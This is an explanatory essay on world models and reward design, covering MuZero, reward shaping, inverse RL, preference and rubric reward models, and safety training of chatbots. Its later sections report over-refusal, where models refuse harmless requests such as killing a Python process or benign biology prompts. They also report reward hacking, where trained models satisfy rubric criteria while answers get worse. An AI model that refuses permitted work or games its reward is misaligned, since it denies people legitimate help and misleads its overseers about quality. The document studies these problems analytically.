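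With the prior restored, planning in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander did better than choosing moves from the prior alone, but the gain was small compared with the gain from planning under the true rules. In Breakout, planning never beat the prior. The gap between searching with and without the prior was generally wider for the learned model than for the true rules, and more simulations didn't close it quickly. He and colleagues suspected that the prior was also keeping the search away from the model's mistakes. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, they found that the model's errors were smaller along the paths searched with the prior than along those searched without it.

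This helps explain how MuZero can play so well with an unreliable model. The prior learns to match the agent's usual play, and the model is most accurate near that play. Jinke He and colleagues also speculate that the model's main benefit is a better representation of values and moves, not the discovery of new strategies by planning.

The model looks better in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times longer than in training, and it did as well as a search that used the exact rules of the game. But the prior and the value network both guided MuZero's search, so the result doesn't show that the model would be accurate far from MuZero's normal play. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation.

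He and colleagues changed the policy that the model had to evaluate but kept each game's reward the same, so their results show only part of the difficulty with a new goal. A new goal usually calls for a different policy, which takes the model into situations where it is less accurate. The model's reward predictions would also be for the wrong goal.

### New goals in the same world

The most direct test of MuZero on new goals is *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021). It compared ordinary MuZero with a version that also had to reconstruct the screen, and with a Q-learning agent built to be as similar to MuZero as possible. The Q-learning agent learns the value of each action and doesn't plan. Procgen is a set of 16 video games that can generate new levels, and its scores here are scaled from 0 to 1. Meta-World is a set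 of tasks for a simulated robot arm, and the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded on unfamiliar tasks.

| Agent | New Procgen levels | New arm tasks, after training on 10 | New arm tasks, after training on 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| MuZero | 0.50 | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 | 25.0% | 18.5% |

Reconstruction helped when the level changed and the goal stayed much the same, but made almost no difference when the goal changed. On Procgen, two methods that predicted hidden states instead of pictures helped even more, with scores of 0.63 and 0.64. For the game Chaser, the researchers also trained a decoder to redraw the screen from MuZero's hidden states. Five steps ahead, ordinary MuZero could no longer predict the character's exact position, but the version with reconstruction still could.

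The results on new goals are hard to interpret. Anand and colleagues suggest that MuZero may overemphasize features that mattered in its training tasks, much as route forecasts trained on regret neglected roads that good routes never used. But the data also came from agents pursuing the old tasks, so a model trained on screens would have had the same gaps. The agents also had to discover what the new task rewarded, because even with a perfect model of the arm they wouldn't have known whether to open a drawer or push a button. And the version with reconstruction kept MuZero's three targets, so the experiment didn't compare MuZero with a model trained only on screens.

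Recent work has mostly taken the task's reward out of the model's training. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) let agents explore for rewards that they computed themselves, such as one for surprising events. During this exploration, the task's reward trained a separate reward predictor and policy but didn't alter the world model. The policy could then practise inside the model before the agent tried the task for real. The task's reward also updated the model only in a later test, where agents adapted to a task by practising it. Before this adaptation, many of the agents matched agents trained on the task itself on 25 body-control tasks with measurements of the body as input. In Craftax, a gathering and crafting game with images as input, the best reached 51% of the performance of agents trained on the task.

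Keller and colleagues also compared ways of training the model. Models trained to reconstruct the observation generally worked best, especially with camera images. A model trained only to match a compressed code of the observation could also transfer well from body measurements when a simulated walker explored in one setting and then had to stand, walk or run. The study shows that models trained without the task's reward can serve several goals. It doesn't show that MuZero's model would have done worse, because none of the models tested learned from values as MuZero's does.

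Another method, *TD-JEPA* (2025), shows that a model can be reusable without predicting pictures. It learns from recorded actions without rewards by predicting its own internal representations over long periods, and it can then produce a policy for a reward given only at test time. It matched or beat the leading alternatives on movement, navigation and object-handling tasks across 13 datasets.

Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, keep a set of symbolic facts in the model and calculate the reward from those facts alone. Their agent can switch to any new reward defined over the same facts without further practice. This is close to storing property labels and changing the decision rule, and it has the same limit. A reward that depends on a fact outside the set would need a new model.

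### Recovering a game's rules from values

Training on values can still capture the rules of a game. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, changed one detail of a state at a time in the game Crafter and recorded how an agent's value estimates responded. They conclude that the value function had formed a world model, although the agent had never trained a separate one. However, responding to a detail is weaker evidence of a world model than predicting what will happen next.

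Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) went further in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* and extracted models that could be used for planning. In a maze with one goal, the value of a square may depend only on its distance from the goal, so values can't distinguish two squares equally far away. A second goal elsewhere can separate them, just as a second function separated the kitchen from the garden. If chance affects the moves, determining the rules takes no more goals than there are states, provided the goals are suitably varied. Without chance, one goal is enough for almost every reward function, though the simple maze is an exception.

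Their method, P-learning, holds an agent's value estimates fixed and adjusts a candidate model until the estimates fit the Bellman equation. They tried it on agents that had learned to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions, then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were close to optimal for goals the agents had never practised, including reaching a particular speed of rotation, even though the agents' rewards had all depended on position. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better on their original goals also contained more accurate models.

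Letcher and colleagues worked with agents that could see the full state and learned a value for each action under several goals. They also knew the reward for each goal. Such an agent doesn't automatically pursue a new goal well, because someone first has to extract its model and plan with it. Nobody applied the method to MuZero. MuZero's hidden states have no fixed meaning, and its models in He and colleagues' experiments had learned from one reward per game.

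## Rewarding outcomes or rewarding choices

MuZero got its rewards from the game. Outside games, engineers usually have to write a reward function or learn one from people's behaviour. They can reward either the state an agent reaches or the choice it makes. Rewarding states is like using property labels, because the agent still has to work out which actions lead to good states. When engineers reward choices, someone has already done much of that work, as with action labels.

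### A blocked corridor

In an invented example, a robot starts on square 2 of a corridor with squares numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and its goal is square 5. A longer route goes up from square 1, along a parallel passage and down to square 5. Each run lasts ten moves, and each move of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. One engineer gives the robot a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, once per run. Another gives it 1 every time it tries to move right, even if a wall stops it. The table compares always moving right with taking the longer route and then moving right until the run ends.

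| Reward | Open corridor, always right | Open corridor, detour | Blocked corridor, always right | Blocked corridor, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 1 for stepping right | 6.51 | 4.08 | 6.51 | 4.08 |

While the corridor is open, both rewards train the robot to go right. Then a barrier falls between squares 3 and 4, and the only way to the goal begins with a step to the left. A robot retrained with the goal reward will learn the detour, but one retrained with the step reward will spend the whole run pushing against the barrier. Without retraining, the robot would push against the barrier whichever reward it had been trained with.

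### Advantage and shaping

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in the same state:

advantage(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of state s under the policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). If the policy is optimal, the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative advantage.

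With the goal reward and the open corridor, square 2 has a value of 0.81. Stepping left first delays reaching the goal until the fifth move, which reduces the return to 0.66, so the advantage is 0 for right and about −0.15 for left. With the barrier in place, the advantage is 0 for left and about −0.10 for right, although the goal hasn't moved. Advantage depends on the layout as well as the goal, so it resembles an action label that also records how bad each mistake is.

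A robot that gets a reward only at the goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Engineers therefore often add rewards for progress, which is called shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a safe way to do this. The engineers give every state a number Φ, its potential, and for each move from s to s′ they add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

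where γ is the discount. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every later step. If the run never ends, or ends in a state with a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. It depends on the starting state and not on what the agent does, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

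Ng and colleagues prove that any other addition to the reward can change the best policy unless the engineers know more about the environment. They trace some known bugs in shaping to such additions. Suppose the robot's run ends only at the goal, and engineers add 1 for every step right. The robot can then earn more by stepping right and left forever than by reaching the goal. If they instead use each square's number as its potential, stepping right from square 2 adds 0.7 and stepping back subtracts 1.2, or 1.08 after discounting. The total is −0.38, the same as for standing still on square 2 for two moves.

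If the potential of each state is its value under the best policy, the shaped reward is the advantage. This makes learning easy, because the best action in each state immediately gets the highest score. Once the barrier blocks the path, the result depends on how the engineers stored the shaped reward. If they stored one number for each square and action, pushing "right" against the barrier at square 3 still scores 0, while the first step of the detour scores −0.15. If they stored the potentials and apply them to the squares the robot actually reaches, each push scores −0.09 and the detour has the higher total score.

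### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. The method proposed by Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's moves from the agent's, while the agent learns to make moves that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. The discriminator's estimate that a move came from the expert is

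D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and f is a learned score. When the agent matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, so exp(f) equals the probability that the expert takes the action. If the expert picks better actions exponentially more often, then f, the logarithm of this probability, is the advantage. So if f can take any value for each state and action, it ends up as the advantage in the training environment, which can be wrong if the environment changes.

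Fu and colleagues avoid this by splitting the score:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term g depends only on the state, and h absorbs the shaping. If the results of actions are not random and the true reward depends only on the state, g provably recovers the true reward and h the value, each up to a constant. Engineers can discard h and use g to train an agent in a new environment.

The proof also assumes that all the environment's states are linked, directly or through a chain of other states. Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach either one from the same state in one move. A corridor where the robot must change squares on every move doesn't meet this assumption, because odd squares are linked only to odd squares and even squares only to even ones. Letting the robot stand still would link them all. Fu and colleagues also prove a converse. If the true reward depends only on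 states, then a learned reward that gives the right policy under every possible change of dynamics must also depend only on states.

The researchers tested the method on two changed environments. In a maze, the agent had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to run forwards after the researchers shrank and disabled two of its legs. They trained a new policy in the changed environment for every row except the one for the copied policy. Higher scores are better.

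| What the researchers carried over | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Learned reward, states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied from the expert | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. With the state-action reward, the agent tried to follow its old path into the wall. The ant with the state-only reward learned to turn round and crawl on its two good legs, but it scored less than half as much as the ant with the true reward. The ants in the middle two rows didn't move forwards.

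Restricting a reward to states isn't enough by itself. An older method that scores whole runs did badly in both tests with or without the restriction, and it had struggled even when the environment stayed the same. The restriction can also lower performance when the environment doesn't change. On the unaltered running task Half-Cheetah, the new method scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a state-action reward, possibly because a state-only reward can't penalize an agent for effort.

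*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a method intended to learn a reward that depends on actions and still transfers to new environments. This is compatible with Fu and colleagues' proof, because a reward can work under the likely changes to an environment even if it fails under some others.

### Which rewards the data can tell apart

Fu and colleagues chose a reward that depends only on states, because demonstrations alone can't separate the true reward from its shaped versions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out how much about the reward remains undetermined even with unlimited data of various kinds.

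| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions best |
| Actions of an expert who makes serious mistakes less often, by a known formula | Shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible moves |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with the same potential at every start, and the rewards for moves that no run can reach |
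| Comparisons without any mistakes | At least the scale of the reward, and sometimes much more |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. Suppose each run is a single move, and the possible results are worth 0, 1 and 3. A judge who never errs would rank the results in the same order if the middle one were worth 2. But the difference matters when choosing between the middle result and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 3, which is worth 1.5 on average. The gamble is better than a certain 1 and worse than a certain 2. A judge who errs more often when the difference is small would prefer the middle result to 0 about 73% of the time if it is worth 1, and 88% if it is worth 2. Engineers can infer the value from these rates only if they know the formula for the judge's mistakes.

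The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. Most of these sources are good enough for finding the best policy in the environment that produced the data, though perfect comparisons are not.

A change of environment can make the ambiguity harmful. Suppose a delivery robot's shortcut leads to a yard that is flooded half the time and dry otherwise. Demonstrations might show that the shortcut is worth 5 on average. That average fits rewards of 10 for a dry yard and 0 for a flooded one, but it also fits the reverse. Once the city drains the yard, the shortcut is worth 10 under the first pair of rewards and 0 under the second.

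Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen for all the actions whose results have changed at once. Whatever average rewards we choose for those actions, some reward function assigns them and still fits the old data perfectly. The proof covers every data source that depends only on the values of actions, including demonstrations. Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behavior are more informative, but they also leave some rewards undetermined. For example, no comparison could have shown the reward for bumping into a barrier, because that was impossible in the open corridor.

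This strong result assumes that a reward can depend on where an action leads. If engineers know that it depends only on the current state, they can rule out many of the alternatives, as Fu and colleagues did. The theorem also covers only which rewards the data allow, and a learning algorithm may still pick a sensible one. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could narrow down the possible rewards.

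### When people judge the decision

A common way to learn a reward is to show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip containing more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, think people's preferences fit regret better, by which they mean how far the actions in a clip fell short of the best ones. In one of their examples, every move earns −1 and each clip contains two moves, so both clips earn −2. But one agent makes the best moves available and has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4. Most viewers would presumably prefer the first agent's clip.

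If people do judge by regret, the algorithm learns an estimate of the advantage, which engineers then mistakenly use as a reward. Using the exact advantage this way does not harm the final policy. The best action in every state scores 0, so no policy can total more than 0, and an agent gets 0 by always taking the best action. An estimate is also harmless if its highest score in every state is 0. Knox and colleagues adjusted their estimates to meet this condition in 90 small grid worlds. Using the adjusted estimates as a reward then gave the same performance as picking the highest-scoring action each time.

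Without the adjustment, a learned estimate rarely meets the condition exactly. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, so the preferences don't determine the constant. The constant matters when an agent can end a run. In the open corridor, stepping right from square 2 and then back has a total advantage of about −0.17. If every score is 0.2 too high, each loop totals about 0.23, and the robot does better by looping forever than by arriving. If the scores are too low, it may do best to end the run as soon as possible, even in a bad place.

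Knox and colleagues did 1,080 training runs on the grid worlds. In 75 of them, using the estimate as a reward gave a different result from picking the highest-scoring action. They could correctly predict the better method in 73 of those 75 from whether an agent could earn a positive total by going round a loop. Including clips that continued past the end of a run, with a reward of 0 for each extra move, also helped. This brought the highest scores closer to 0, though not all the way.

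These experiments used simulated preferences, so they show what would follow if people judged by regret, not how often people do. The researchers also left the environment unchanged. In a new environment, even a perfect estimate of the old advantage could lead to the wrong move, as the state-action rewards did in the maze.

The usual way to train a chatbot on people's preferences treats each answer as a complete task with no later reward. A company trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Knox and colleagues point out that the procedure is the same whether the score is a reward or an advantage, since the best answer has the highest score either way. The difference could matter if the company added up the scores over a conversation. If every score were too high, training would then reward the chatbot for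 keeping the user talking.

### One overall preference or several ratings

A reward model for language usually gives each answer a single score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose answer A gets 5 for correctness and 1 for brevity, while B gets 4 for each. If correctness counts for 90% of the total, A wins 4.6 to 4.0. If the two qualities count equally, B wins 4.0 to 3.0. The label "A is better" doesn't record the ratings or the weights. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes preferences this way and adds that the relevant qualities and their weights can change from one comparison to the next.

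An overall preference is therefore like a verdict, while separate ratings are more like property labels. A rating such as helpfulness is less like a property label because it is close to an overall judgement.

Ratings and preferences used to be hard to compare because researchers had collected them for different sets of answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), from NVIDIA, added preferences to a collection that already had ratings and compared models trained on each kind of label. A model that combined both scored 94.1 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. In October 2024, it ranked above more than 140 other models.

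Joint training also helped in a later study, *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025). Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 2B, with one output for the overall score and others for the ratings. The outputs share internal features, so learning the ratings can improve the overall score. The table gives results on RewardBench.

| Training labels | Output used | 40,000 comparisons, 20,000 rated answers | 400,000 comparisons, 240,000 rated answers |
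|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Overall score | 64.2 | 68.2 |
| Ratings | Ratings | 55.8 | 50.6 |
| Both | Overall score | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| Both | Ratings | 65.4 | 63.6 |

The low scores for ratings alone are weak evidence against ratings. Those models learned from different and fewer answers, and a language model had supplied the ratings in the larger collection. RewardBench also tests which answer is better overall, which is the judgment that comparisons record directly. The researchers combined the jointly trained ratings into one score with a plain average, so verbosity could count as much as correctness.

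The researchers then used prompts from a different source to test for reward hacking, in which a language model raises its reward without improving its answers. A larger reward model was used to score the answers' true quality. With Gemma 2B as the base model, quality kept rising when the jointly trained model supplied the reward. When GRM, the leading earlier method, supplied it, quality fell as the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches. With a bigger base model, Mistral 7B, the earlier methods showed no clear reward hacking, but joint training still gave better results. The model used to score quality was itself trained on overall preferences, so the test couldn't detect faults that those preferences miss.

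### Rubrics and what they leave out

A rubric breaks the judgement down further, into a list of written criteria for each prompt. A second language model marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

reward = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

A rubric for a question about a patient's symptoms might give a high weight to naming the right diagnosis and a low weight to mentioning the typical treatment. Engineers can also extract such labels from people's written comments. *RLBFF* (2025) turns comments into yes-or-no answers about named principles, such as clarity or accuracy, and trains a reward model to predict the answer for one principle at a time.

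Rubrics and overall scores have different strengths. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares learned rubrics with Skywork, a reward model that gives a single score. Skywork averaged 90.3 over three benchmarks, compared with 87.2 for the rubrics. On precise instructions, the rubrics scored 81.9 and Skywork 64.1, perhaps because requirements such as "exactly three examples" are easy to check separately. On safety questions in the same benchmark, Skywork scored 96.7 and the rubrics 72.4, but Skywork had trained on preferences collected specifically for safety.

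A rubric's main weakness is that it can't reward a quality nobody listed. An overall preference can reflect such a quality even if the annotator couldn't name it. Elluswamy similarly argues for copying good drivers because their recordings contain trade-offs that engineers couldn't write down.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this happening in training. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, but judges of the same class preferred the original model's when they compared the answers without a rubric. The trained model had learned to satisfy the listed criteria, while unlisted qualities such as relevance and conciseness got worse. More careful marking reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

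Another method changes the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the judge used in training and a stronger one. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), it addresses this gap by leaving out a random part of the rubric at every step, so that the model never trains on the same version twice. This may stop a model from tailoring its answers to particular criteria, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

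Missing criteria matter most when a rubric has to rank good answers against each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Chasing the Tail* that errors in ranking the best answers do the most damage, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest. They had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone, then revise them after looking for differences between pairs of strong answers. In one medical case, two strong answers got the same score until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging.

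Language models trained on the revised medical rubrics won 34.4% of comparisons with a stronger model, up from 21.7% with the first versions. They could also be trained for longer before their answers got worse. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, so its first lists had left out qualities that affected its own judgements. Even after the revisions, the rubrics matched its overall judgement on only 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

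*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey that favours rubrics, cites a proof that any fixed, finite list of criteria completely misses some possible reward. The survey uses the proof to argue against single scores, but as stated it applies to rubrics too. The proof doesn't show that anybody cares about the missed reward, so the training experiments are stronger evidence of a practical problem.

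### Reusing ratings with new weights

Like other property labels, separate ratings can be reused, because engineers can combine them differently when priorities change. *FaST* (2025) does this for individual users. It keeps a fixed reward model for each feature of an answer, and the reward for a user is

reward = sum of (user's weight for the feature × score for the feature)

Only the weights are new for each user, and FaST learns them from the answers that the user picks in a short questionnaire.

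*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to the model that writes the answers. The model has a separate output layer for each goal, and engineers choose how much weight each layer gets when the model generates text. In mathematics teaching, engineers could trade accuracy against engagement by changing these weights, without retraining the model. When helpfulness and honesty conflicted, the layer for each goal did best on that goal, and weighting the layers equally gave a compromise. This is good evidence that a model can keep several goals separate, but the researchers had to choose the goals before training.

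Models trained on overall preferences can also adapt if they receive information about the new context. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) gives a reward model example comparisons alongside the answers it scores. As the share of examples that favoured answering over refusing rose from 0 to 100%, the reward model became steadily better at recognising when to answer and worse at recognising when to refuse. *RewardAnything* (2025) instead gives the reward model a written principle and tests it on principles absent from training.

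Such adaptation is still unreliable. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on sets of four answers in different styles, each paired with a prompt it suits. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent reward model that gives a single score, averaged about 70%. Separate ratings wouldn't solve this on their own, because someone would still have to decide that brevity matters more for the definition than for the workshop.

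The decision context therefore includes the weights and the rule for combining the ratings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under a weighted sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for failing a critical one. Suppose a medical rubric gives 3 points for the right diagnosis and 1 point for each of five easier items. An answer with the wrong diagnosis and all the easier items gets 5/8, while one with the right diagnosis and a single easier item gets 4/8. If the rule gives no points without the right diagnosis, the first answer gets 0. The two rules use the same criteria and ratings but train a chatbot to do different things.

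Better ways of combining marks can improve results. *MatrixReward* (2026) averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks of open-ended answers, compared with 57.4 for SAW, which adjusts the weights of the criteria. But MatrixReward also compares answers in pairs on each criterion, so the gap doesn't come from the weights alone.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) keeps the criteria in an editable text and combines the results outside the language model that judges the answers. An engineer can then find and change a bad criterion, which is much harder when a single learned score contains all the trade-offs. The engineer still needs some basis for the change. FaST gets its weights from users' overall choices, so even a system built from separate ratings can depend on overall preferences to decide how much each rating counts.

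## Harmful requests, refusals and written rules in language models

When a company trains a chatbot, a safety label can describe the request, say how the chatbot should respond, or describe its reply. Suppose someone asks how car thieves work. An annotator could label the request harmful or harmless, which is a property label, or a verdict if a written rule defines "harmful". The annotator could instead write "refuse" or "answer", which is an action label. Or the annotator could judge whether the chatbot's reply is safe, which is again a property label or a verdict.

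Labels for harm and refusal don't always agree. A chatbot can respond safely to a thief by explaining how owners protect their cars, and it can refuse a harmless question. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) scores refusal and harm separately, because a reply that doesn't refuse hasn't necessarily complied. However, its "harmful" label also covers replies that only repeat the request or begin to comply.

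### Refusing to kill a Python process

In refusal training, engineers pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model to imitate the refusals. The model may then also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks "How to kill a python process" in order to stop a program written in the language Python. A safety-trained model may refuse because the request contains the words "how to kill a python". XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts.

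A refusal label applies to a whole request and doesn't mark the part that made it harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants help making a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. Only the deception is objectionable, but a model trained to refuse the request also learns to associate refusal with "create a video" and "can you help me".

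To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally. They trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which before training had refused under 4% of the cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of the cleaned-up ones. When the training also included ordinary harmless requests, each with four times the weight of a harmful one, it still refused 71%. It refused 45% of vaguer rewrites that shared less of the original wording.

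Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced refusals of harmless requests much more when the added ones resembled the harmful ones. The model refused 96% of the school maths problems in one test when about 22,000 general instructions were added, but only 1% with 248 harmless requests built from the harmful ones. With those 248 requests, it still refused more than half of the prompts in two tests of harmless requests that look harmful, and it answered about 8% of the harmful requests in another test, up from 1.4%.

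These figures come from much cruder training than large companies use, and Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". But the comparison shows that the refusal labels lacked pairs of requests with nearly the same wording and different labels, which teach the model that the wording isn't the reason for refusing.

### Over-refusal in current models

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation across 21 models between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. If the models differed only in how cautious they were, those that refused more harmless requests would comply with fewer harmful ones. They therefore also seem to differ in how well they tell harmful requests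 from harmless ones. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to create a website because it would feature "debatable content".

The AI company Anthropic reports very low over-refusal rates on everyday safety topics for its recent Claude models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and says that Opus 5's rates are among the lowest of any recent model. The results are more mixed in computer security. On one set of coding tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

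Scientists may be refused more often. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts 91.7% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. There were only 12 benign prompts, each tried five times, so these rates may not hold for biology questions in general. Refusals also depended on how the prompts were framed. Over the whole test, which includes riskier prompts, Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the time in the standard version and 86.7% of the time under one alternative framing.

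Users encounter both a model's own refusals and blocks from separate classifiers that companies add. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, outside testers found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and passed them to an older model. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic says the classifiers for the later Fable 5.1 produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but will still block some harmless uses as a precaution.

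### Grading the answer instead of the request

In 2025 OpenAI changed the main target of its safety training from the request to the answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain why with two questions about igniting a firework material from a distance. Both ask for the same technical details, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other sounds more suspicious. The model o3, which had gone through refusal training, answered the first in full and refused the second. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, so the tone of the request was a poor guide to whether the answer would be safe.

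The new method, safe completion, begins with examples. A model drafts replies with the relevant written rule in front of it, and engineers then train the model to produce such replies without seeing the rule. It learns to answer fully, to give general information without the dangerous details, or to decline and offer an alternative. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

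with both scores between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives and clear explanations as well as direct answers. The table applies the formula to a question about how thieves steal cars, with invented scores. OpenAI's rule allows broad overviews of common methods.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
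| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Overview with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Overview of common methods | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Adding the scores would give the instructions 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1. As with rubrics, adding would let a high score on one quality make up for a serious failure on another, and multiplying prevents this.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained using safe completions. Reviewers saw pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without knowing which model had produced each one. Three to five people judged each pair by their own idea of safety rather than OpenAI's rules.

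| | Refusal training | Safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The first two columns give a controlled comparison, which is better evidence than the comparison between o3 and GPT-5, because those two models differ in many other ways. In the controlled comparison, the share of replies that reviewers called clearly unsafe also fell by a third.

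An automatic grader gave similar results on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completion made the controlled model safer mainly on requests that could serve either a good or a bad purpose. On clearly malicious requests about illegal acts, it led to slightly more unsafe answers than refusal training did, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were minor. GPT-5's failures were less severe than o3's. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

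Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from how the grader measured it. The grader's four-point scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a reply that offers safety education one point more. The controlled model's score on malicious requests rose by more than a point, but users may not have gotten what they wanted. The reviewers' preferences are more convincing because the reviewers weren't given that scale. The experiment compared two complete training methods, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the example replies.

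Safe completion still requires judging requests. If a user says "I want to blow up this building", OpenAI's rule requires a refusal even when the information would otherwise be allowed. The safety score also depends on a rule that can change. OpenAI used to ask whether a request sought instructions for wrongdoing, and now asks whether the answer would make harm materially easier. Someone with only the old grades couldn't work out the new ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) more cautiously keeps the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, but tries to make the refusals more constructive.

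### Small statements about a reply

OpenAI had earlier tried to make safety training easier to update by splitting the judgement of a reply into smaller judgements. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe two problems with relying on people's overall preferences. Some annotators favoured replies that gave users at risk of self-harm a US suicide hotline number, which was no help to users in other countries. The first model trained on the human labels also refused every safe request in the evaluation, because the training data had too few comparisons in which refusing a safe request ranked low.

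Their method uses two sets of written rules. One sorts requests by content, and the other assigns each kind of request an ideal response, such as a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal or a full answer. A language model then estimates the probability that each of about 20 statements is true of a reply, for example "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". The statements resemble the criteria in a rubric, and the total reward is

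total reward = helpfulness reward + sum of (weight × probability that the statement is true)

Suppose "criticises the user" has a weight of −2. A refusal that the grader thinks is 90% likely to be critical loses 1.8 points.

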